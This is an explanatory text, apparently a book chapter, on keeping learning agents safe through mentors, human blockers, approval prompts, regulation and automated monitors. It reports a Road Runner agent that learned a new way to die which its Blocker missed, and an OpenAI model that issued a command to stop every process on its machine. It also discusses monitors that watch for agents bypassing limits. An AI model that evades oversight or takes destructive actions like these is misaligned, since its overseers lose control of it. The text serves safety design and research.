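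DAgger improves the next version of the agent, but the correction may come too late for the current one, which has often already acted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that DAgger's theory also assumes that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be and that designers can restart the environment as often as they like. They describe later versions that add a detector so that the teacher need not label everything. In one, the teacher takes over when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough. Another starts asking for help when the predicted error passes an upper threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. This results in more requests but fewer separate interruptions, which may suit a teacher who has other work to do.

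### Learning without a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked whether an agent can learn from a mentor without restarts and without a single catastrophe. At each of T steps, their agent observes a state and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t(s,a) be the probability that action a in state s causes no catastrophe at step t. The probability of getting through the whole run is then the product of these values. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. The regret is

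R = Π μ_t(s_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(s_t, agent's action),

where Π multiplies over all the steps. The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of steps with requests to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, where only the average regret per step has to approach zero and the total can keep growing.

To learn from a limited number of answers, the agent must be able to apply advice from one state in similar ones. The assumption that allows this is *local generalisation*. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for some constant L

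|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

In other words, following the advice for s′ in a nearby state s is almost as safe as following the advice for s itself. Suppose the mentor recommends walking pace on a 5-degree ramp and L is 0.001 per degree. Going at that pace on a 7-degree ramp then adds at most 0.002 to the probability of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own choice there. The agent needs to measure distances between states, but it does not need to know L.

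Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of requests approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, for example, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 times, at least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and it guesses wrongly on about 45% of steps. Its chance of finishing without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

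The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity, and that the states are not too concentrated in a small region. If the limit on complexity is stricter, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the states. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor's answers, and picks a policy to follow based on the weights. It sometimes asks for help at random so that it keeps learning. It also asks whenever the current state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. This check counts only the mentor's answers to earlier requests made for the same reason. If the robot proposes to speed up, a nearby state in which the mentor braked does not make the current state familiar. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the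 distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

### How quickly the requests decline

In the 2024 paper, the number of requests grows at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic and other factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowered this bound to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks. The table leaves out all the other factors, so it shows the trend but doesn't predict actual numbers.

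| Dimensions (n) | Share of requests in a million steps, 2024 | Share of requests in a million steps, 2025 | Increase in run length that halves the 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 4.2 million times |

The agent eventually stops needing help, but with ten dimensions this takes far too long to be useful. It needs answers throughout the state space, and the number of separate regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The newer paper suggests starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent does not have to cover the whole space by asking.

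The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when some actions are irreversible. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If an agent shuts itself out of a good part of the building on the first day, the comparison therefore counts all the reward it misses afterwards. The total shortfall is at most T + 1 times the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe over the run. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

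Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it must measure distances between states perfectly. Their defence of local generalisation also depends heavily on how states are described. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argue, a good description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This is mathematically sound, but whoever builds the distance measure would have to know about the jump.

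### Acting alone only where plausible models agree

Cohen and colleagues' agent does not need distances. It considers many possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. It then ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent takes a given action by itself with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to that action. These minimums often add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

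For example, the delivery robot might have four models of how a person would approach a ramp:

| Model | Weight | Probability of driving slowly | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, models A, B and C are plausible, and the robot drives slowly with probability 0.5, stops with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.005, model D is also plausible, so the probability of driving slowly falls to 0.1 and the probability of asking rises to 0.6. If all the models agreed that the person drives slowly half the time and stops half the time, the robot would never ask. A detector based on the agent's confidence would ask in that case, because it cannot distinguish a person who varies their choices from one whose choices are unknown.

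The guarantee requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among the candidates. If that model's initial weight is w, it always remains plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%. As long as the true model remains plausible, the agent is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take it. Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that is sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the agent in control, though the bound on its probability falls very slowly as its probability under the demonstrator falls.

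A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and k is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ k(24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite even over an endless run, so the probability of asking must approach zero. But dividing α by 10 makes the bound 1,000 times as large. Designers also have to estimate w because nobody knows in advance which model is true.

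The bound is extremely loose. In a simulated travel agency, the agent learned to recommend restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If these models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of its recommendations, and no client quit. However, the true model was always among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. If every candidate model for the delivery robot were based on dry floors, they could all give the same wrong speed for a wet ramp, and the robot would not ask for help.

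### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

One objection to all these methods is that an unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous. If a robot stops to ask for help at every newly painted wall, people may stop reading its requests carefully. An agent that asks can, however, learn from the answer. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, a harmless new state becomes familiar once the mentor has responded. The method of Cohen and colleagues can ignore new paint from the start if all the plausible models predict that it makes no difference. The objection is more serious for SafeQIL, which has no mentor to confirm that an undemonstrated state is safe.

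The opposite error is worse, because an agent that mistakes a dangerous state for a familiar one does not ask for help. CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of to the coin, is a good test for this error because the Coin's position is the only important change. Trinh and colleagues ran such an agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and let it request actions from a second agent that had trained on such levels. Asking always helped, but detectors based on the agent's confidence did worse than asking at random. They usually triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Deep SVDD detectors did about as well as random requests.

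The agent also asked for help about as often in the changed levels as in training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of training confidence, for example, it asked on about 20% of steps in both. The rate would have risen if the agent had become generally less confident in the changed levels.

To find out why the detectors failed, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the changed levels, only to decide when to ask for help. The policy that received the game's image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy received only the agent's internal representation of the image, and it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). The agent's network had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so a detector that relied on the network could not detect that the coin had moved.

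Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor, once asked, kept control for the rest of the level. Ensembles and Deep SVDD still did no better than choosing levels at random for the mentor to play. Asking when confidence was low did better this time, probably because a mentor who takes over at the wall can still go back for the coin. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked, because levels that the agent fails to finish last longer and so give it more chances to ask. As Plaut points out, this works only because going to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. If a robot drives down the stairs before asking for help, the mentor can't prevent the fall.

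These results do not rule out better detectors. The policy that received the image shows that the information was available, although it had the advantage of being trained on the changed levels. Designers could run a detector directly on the robot's sensors, so that it does not depend on what the policy learned. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for comparing such methods across several domains. Its agents have no contact with experts in training and must decide when to hand over control in changed environments. Designers should not rely on a detector as the only protection until it has passed tests with changes like those expected in deployment.

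### When the agent cannot wait

Help takes time to arrive. If a mentor needs 20 seconds to respond, a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 metres while it waits. Plaut proposes that the agent act cautiously until help comes, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. Stopping suits a robot in a corridor, but it is not always safe. A language-model agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable.

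Designers can deal with part of this problem by allowing the agent to enter only states in which it can wait safely for as long as a mentor might take to respond. This applies the idea of a control invariant safe set to waiting. The robot would ask at the top of a ramp instead of halfway down, and the language-model agent would ask before changing the first record. Sudden events, such as a child running out of a doorway, still require a shield or a backup controller that acts immediately.

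Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that must choose at each step between its trained policy and a safe fallback that earns zero. The trained policy can earn at most 1 point per step but may lose any amount. The agent knows how far each state is from familiar conditions, and the policy's reward can change only gradually with that distance. When the agent uses the fallback, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

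The algorithm divides the states into small regions. In regions close to familiar conditions, where the possible loss is limited, it tries the policy and stops using it once the evidence shows that the policy does harm there. In regions too far from familiar conditions, it always uses the fallback. The longer the agent will operate, the further out it may explore. If the states come independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero, though slowly when a state has many dimensions.

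Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution has limits. Suppose that an agent has 1,000 steps and every state it meets is very unfamiliar. Following its policy might earn 1 point at every step or lose 999 at every step. The agent could lose 999 points by trying the policy once, or miss out on 1,000 by never trying it. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in both cases, so an agent in such conditions needs a mentor or more training.

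### When the mentor does not know

A mentor can be wrong too, especially in a situation that is new to everyone. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that does equally well has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

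The mentor does not have to be the best at the task, however. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The proof covers only a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

How much a mentor can help also depends on the question. The vase's owner can tell the coffee robot whether the vase matters, because that depends on what people want. Whether a ramp is too slippery depends on physical facts, and a mentor watching through the robot's camera may not see the soap on it. Designers should therefore give the mentor safe options for when they don't know the answer, such as sending the robot by another route or asking someone nearby to check the floor.

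## Having people check every action

An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure will not ask in a dangerous state that looks familiar. Designers can avoid this problem by having a person, the overseer, check every action and block dangerous ones before they take effect. Programmers do this when they approve each command of a coding agent, and drivers who supervise self-driving cars do something similar. An overseer can recognise dangers that nobody wrote into a shield. But this protection lasts only as long as the overseer pays attention, and the overseer's work grows with every action.

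### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs a clear view of the state and the proposed action, but coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Watching an agent work is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Participants also became less aware of the rest of the page.

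The overseer must have time to judge each action before it takes effect. If a robot chooses ten actions a second, a person has a tenth of a second to judge each one, which is too short. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. Designers can slow down a simulator or a task on a computer, but not a robot already rolling down a ramp.

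The overseer also has to recognise danger. Manheim and Homewood argue that people cannot meaningfully supervise a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't know what a change will affect. Evidence that does not come from the agent helps, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists it among the requirements as an independent basis for judgment. An overseer who reads only the agent's summary of a command will miss any error that the summary repeats.

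Blocking an action helps only if the overseer can substitute a safe one. If even full braking cannot stop a delivery robot on a soapy ramp, the overseer must intervene before the robot reaches the ramp. The overseer also has to stay attentive, since a dangerous action can follow thousands of harmless ones.

### Human blocking in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic experiment on this kind of supervision, which tested whether an agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down video game and saw each action the agent proposed. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the reward.

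The program recorded each state and proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. It gave each action a score and blocked those above a threshold. The researchers could start with a low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

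Nobody is harmed when an Atari agent loses, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The overseer could prevent all of them at the last moment and so did not need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
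| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision |

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

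The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter, so safety in this game did not depend on what the agent had learned. However, the forbidden zone was always in the same place and was very easy to recognise.

### Why agents trained with penalties relapsed

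Saunders and colleagues compared this method with penalties alone. A person blocked the comparison agents' catastrophic actions at first. After that, the agents were no longer blocked but received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could get in an episode, so an agent could not gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

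Agents that sample actions from their policy will sometimes choose a bad one, which might have explained the relapses. To check, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still supervising it. They varied whether the agent kept learning and how it chose its actions.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Random, according to the policy | 12 |
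| Continues | Always the most probable action | 79 |
| Stopped | Random, according to the policy | 3 |
| Stopped | Always the most probable action | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, so Saunders and colleagues attribute the relapses to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old lesson as it learns new ones. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Updates for other situations change the same network, which gradually loses the lesson until the agent tries the action again and is penalised. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

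Freezing the policy before deployment prevents this kind of relapse. An agent that continues to learn needs a safeguard that stays on, however well it behaved in its last test.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of moving on to the unfamiliar second level. This rewarded the agent for finding ways to die that the Blocker didn't prevent. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual method and kept the death rate low for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker presumably didn't stop this because the position looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

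The Blocker was trained on the mistakes of an inexperienced agent but later had to check the actions of one with millions of frames of practice. The researchers had tested it on held-out records, but these came from the same inexperienced agent and so could not show how well the Blocker would work on a practised one. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to supervise for further periods as the agent's behaviour changes.

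Human error also contributed. The researchers searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After they retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseers were two of the paper's authors, and they made these mistakes even though they knew exactly what to look for. People with less interest in the result would probably make more mistakes.

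### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time a person must spend before a Blocker can take over:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the average time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations it takes to get one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

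C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The time was this short because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days without a break. Collecting the examples that would let an automated system replace the overseer therefore takes longer when the agent is safer to begin with.

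Designers can reduce ρ by provoking dangerous actions in a simulator. If one in ten observations were catastrophic, the Pong examples would take only 16 minutes. Designers can also let the person rest while the agent is far from danger, but this requires a detector that never misses a new hazard.

Some dangers occur only in places that take the agent a long time to reach. The researchers estimated that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Checking 100 million actions at one second each would take a person 3.2 years without a break, or more than 13 years at 40 hours a week.

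If no Blocker ever takes over, people must check every action for as long as the agent is in use. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and an overseer needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Checking them all would take about 42 person-hours a day, so the hospital would need more than five people on eight-hour shifts to supervise one robot, which is enough staff to deliver the parcels without it.

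### How often people approve an agent's commands

Coding agents provide the most evidence on how people check actions in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates do not prove that users were careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of them.

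Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Many people call this decline *approval fatigue*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites similar results for security warnings, which people notice less after seeing them many times. But fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a project that was not their own. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic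 published the study to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat it with people working on their own projects.

According to the same article, 62% of users had turned off approval requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, which works when a mistake develops slowly or is easy to undo.

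*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions be approved automatically, and in 31, the approval request did not explain what the command would do; a few involved both. Such reports cannot show how often approval fails, because they leave out cases where a careful user prevented the harm.

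### Mistakes that look like finished work

When nothing appears to be wrong with an agent's work, an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is safe. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they still handed in the defective code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

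Time spent on the task and programming skill were better predictors of whether participants fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation that needs overseers should therefore look for people who know the task well, and should not assume that regular users of agents are good at supervising them.

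A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after one in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups were small, and across all tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Feedback looks more promising. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the last three. Practice may explain part of the improvement. An employer could give similar feedback by planting harmless test requests among the real ones and telling overseers which they missed. This would also measure how many dangerous actions they catch, which the approval rate doesn't show.

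### Attention in supervised driving

Supervising a car takes more attention, because the driver gets no approval requests to signal when to look. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres while the driver glances away for two seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research showing that people can become complacent about reliable automation and monitor it less closely, so drivers may also become less watchful when a car rarely makes mistakes.

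This loss of attention is one part of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and keeping them skilled at the task itself. For the delivery robot, this could mean that overseers regularly drive it by remote control. These proposals are based on research into other kinds of automation, and it is still unclear how much they would help with AI agents.

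### Asking less often and at better moments

Designers can save people's attention for the actions that matter most. One way is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and automatically approve everything it does there. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that this reduced the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. At that rate, a session with 200 requests would have only 32, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has configured it correctly.

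Designers can also sort actions by risk. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests letting an agent read information without interruption but requiring confirmation before it changes anything. Claude Code's newer automatic mode also allows edits to files within the project, because programmers can review and undo them, and sends riskier actions to an automated monitor. An overseer of the delivery robot could similarly approve each trip down a ramp and leave the individual wheel commands to a shield.

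Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for comparing such arrangements, which is the product of three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation.

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the overseer, detection is the share of those that the overseer recognises, and remediation is the share of recognised dangers that the overseer prevents. Multiplying the three gives the share of all dangerous actions that are prevented. Suppose that blocking always works. If the agent asks about every action and a tired overseer detects 5% of the dangerous ones, 5% are prevented. If it asks only about risky actions, which include 90% of the dangerous ones, and the overseer stays fresh enough to detect 17% of those, about 15% are prevented. That is three times as many, but about 85% of the dangerous actions still get through. Reducing the number of requests is therefore not enough if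 people cannot recognise the danger.

Another option is to review several steps at once. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking an agent's work at intermediate points with checking it only at the end. Their method places checks to minimise the expected total task time, including the time to find an error and redo the steps after it. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average. In an earlier interview, one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but the main experiment did not include that option.

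Zhou and colleagues aimed to save time, and the best review points for saving time may not be the safest. If a batch of ten steps includes deleting a database, a review after the tenth step comes too late. For safety, a batch should end just before any action that nobody can undo.

People can also review a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may reject many because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. The agent may also depart from the plan they approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

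### Control, oversight and the law

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" without specifying whether a person must be able to prevent harm or only discover it. Manheim and Homewood therefore distinguish control from oversight. *Control* takes place before or during an agent's operation and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* mostly takes place afterwards or at management level, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage and make failures less likely to recur. For example, blocking the robot's commands is control. Reading its logs the next morning is oversight, which can help someone correct a wrong delivery but comes too late to prevent a fall.

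Oversight and control overlap when a person watches an agent and steps in if something goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood classify the watching as active oversight, but point out that it prevents harm only if the person also has some means of control. They warn that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions may only make an automated process appear supervised.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A stop button that cut a flying drone's motors would not meet the last requirement.

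Article 14 requires both oversight and control, as Manheim and Homewood use the terms. Monitoring a system and reversing its decisions are forms of oversight, while overriding a decision before it takes effect and stopping the system are forms of control. People must have these powers, but the law does not generally require them to check every action. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

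Article 14 comes closest to requiring a check of every decision in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently misses half of the errors, together they miss only a quarter, but the second check adds little if the same misleading photograph deceives both.

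The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave one guard a stop button for fifty robots would be giving the guard authority but probably not the necessary support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

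Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. The programming experiment supports this concern, because its participants knew the limits of the automatic checks and still missed most of the hidden defects. An organisation could therefore meet the awareness requirement and still have overseers who approve dangerous actions.

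## Handing the checks to a monitor and reducing supervision in stages

A monitor is an automated system that judges an agent's actions in place of a person. It does not tire, and it can check far more actions than a hospital could pay people to review. For a language-model agent, the monitor is often another language model, because whether sending an email or deleting a file is harmful depends on the contents and on what the user wanted.

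### What a monitor sees and decides

Suppose a hospital uses a language-model agent to order supplies. The monitor receives the manager's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its latest command and the results of earlier commands. It returns a category of concern and a severity, and the designers' rule turns these into a decision.

| Agent's action | Monitor's assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
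| Look up how many gloves are left | No concern | Allow |
| Order the usual number of gloves | No concern | Allow |
| Order fifty times the usual number | Costly, possibly a mistake | Ask the manager |
| Delete last year's orders | Hard to undo, possibly a mistake | Ask the manager |
| Send patients' names to a supplier | Severe data leak | Block |

The monitor should block actions that no legitimate task requires. The manager should decide cases that depend on what the manager wants, since the monitor may be unable to tell whether the old orders still matter.

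The agent's reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The monitor therefore also needs to see the agent's commands.

The monitor also needs to check commands together, because each one could look routine on its own. For example, the supply agent might copy a patient list to a file, compress the file and attach it to a message. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that works for long periods without help. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the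 work continue if the alarm was false.

### What OpenAI reports about its monitors

OpenAI described several such systems in 2026. One of the earlier ones monitored the company's internal coding agents and, according to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. In five months, the system covered tens of millions of runs, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

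A count of alarms bounds the rate of severe failures only if the monitor would have detected them. If the monitor detects a share r of severe failures, the usual bound of 3/n for n trials without an alarm becomes 3/(rn). For ten million such trials and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.6 severe failures per million runs. If the monitor cannot detect some new kind of failure, r is zero for that kind and there is no bound on its rate.

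A later system monitors the model in several stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the piece of text it produces in one step). The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power and look for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

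The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is the right default when a missed catastrophe would do much more harm than an interruption.

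These accounts are more informative about cost and delay than about misses. To test the monitor for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish the counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a miss rate. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out and did no damage. The rating seems to reflect what happened rather than what could have happened. A hospital should rate its own incidents by what could have happened.

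OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the protection depends on how an application connects to the model. In some set-ups the monitor can stop a conversation, while in others it can only send alerts. It does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, a common interface. The guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that the monitor can miss problems and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's work.

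### A million actions with ten catastrophes

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when catastrophes are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of which would be catastrophic, and the monitor misses 5% of catastrophic actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor catches 9.5 catastrophic actions, misses 0.5, and flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

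The chance that a flagged action is really catastrophic is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of actions that are catastrophic, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 1 in 1,050. The table compares this monitor with a more sensitive one and a less sensitive one, and assumes that a person needs 15 seconds to review each flag.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Catastrophes missed | Harmless actions flagged | Real catastrophes among flags | Review time |
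|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 208 hours |
| 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 42 hours |
| 20% | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 126 | 4 hours |

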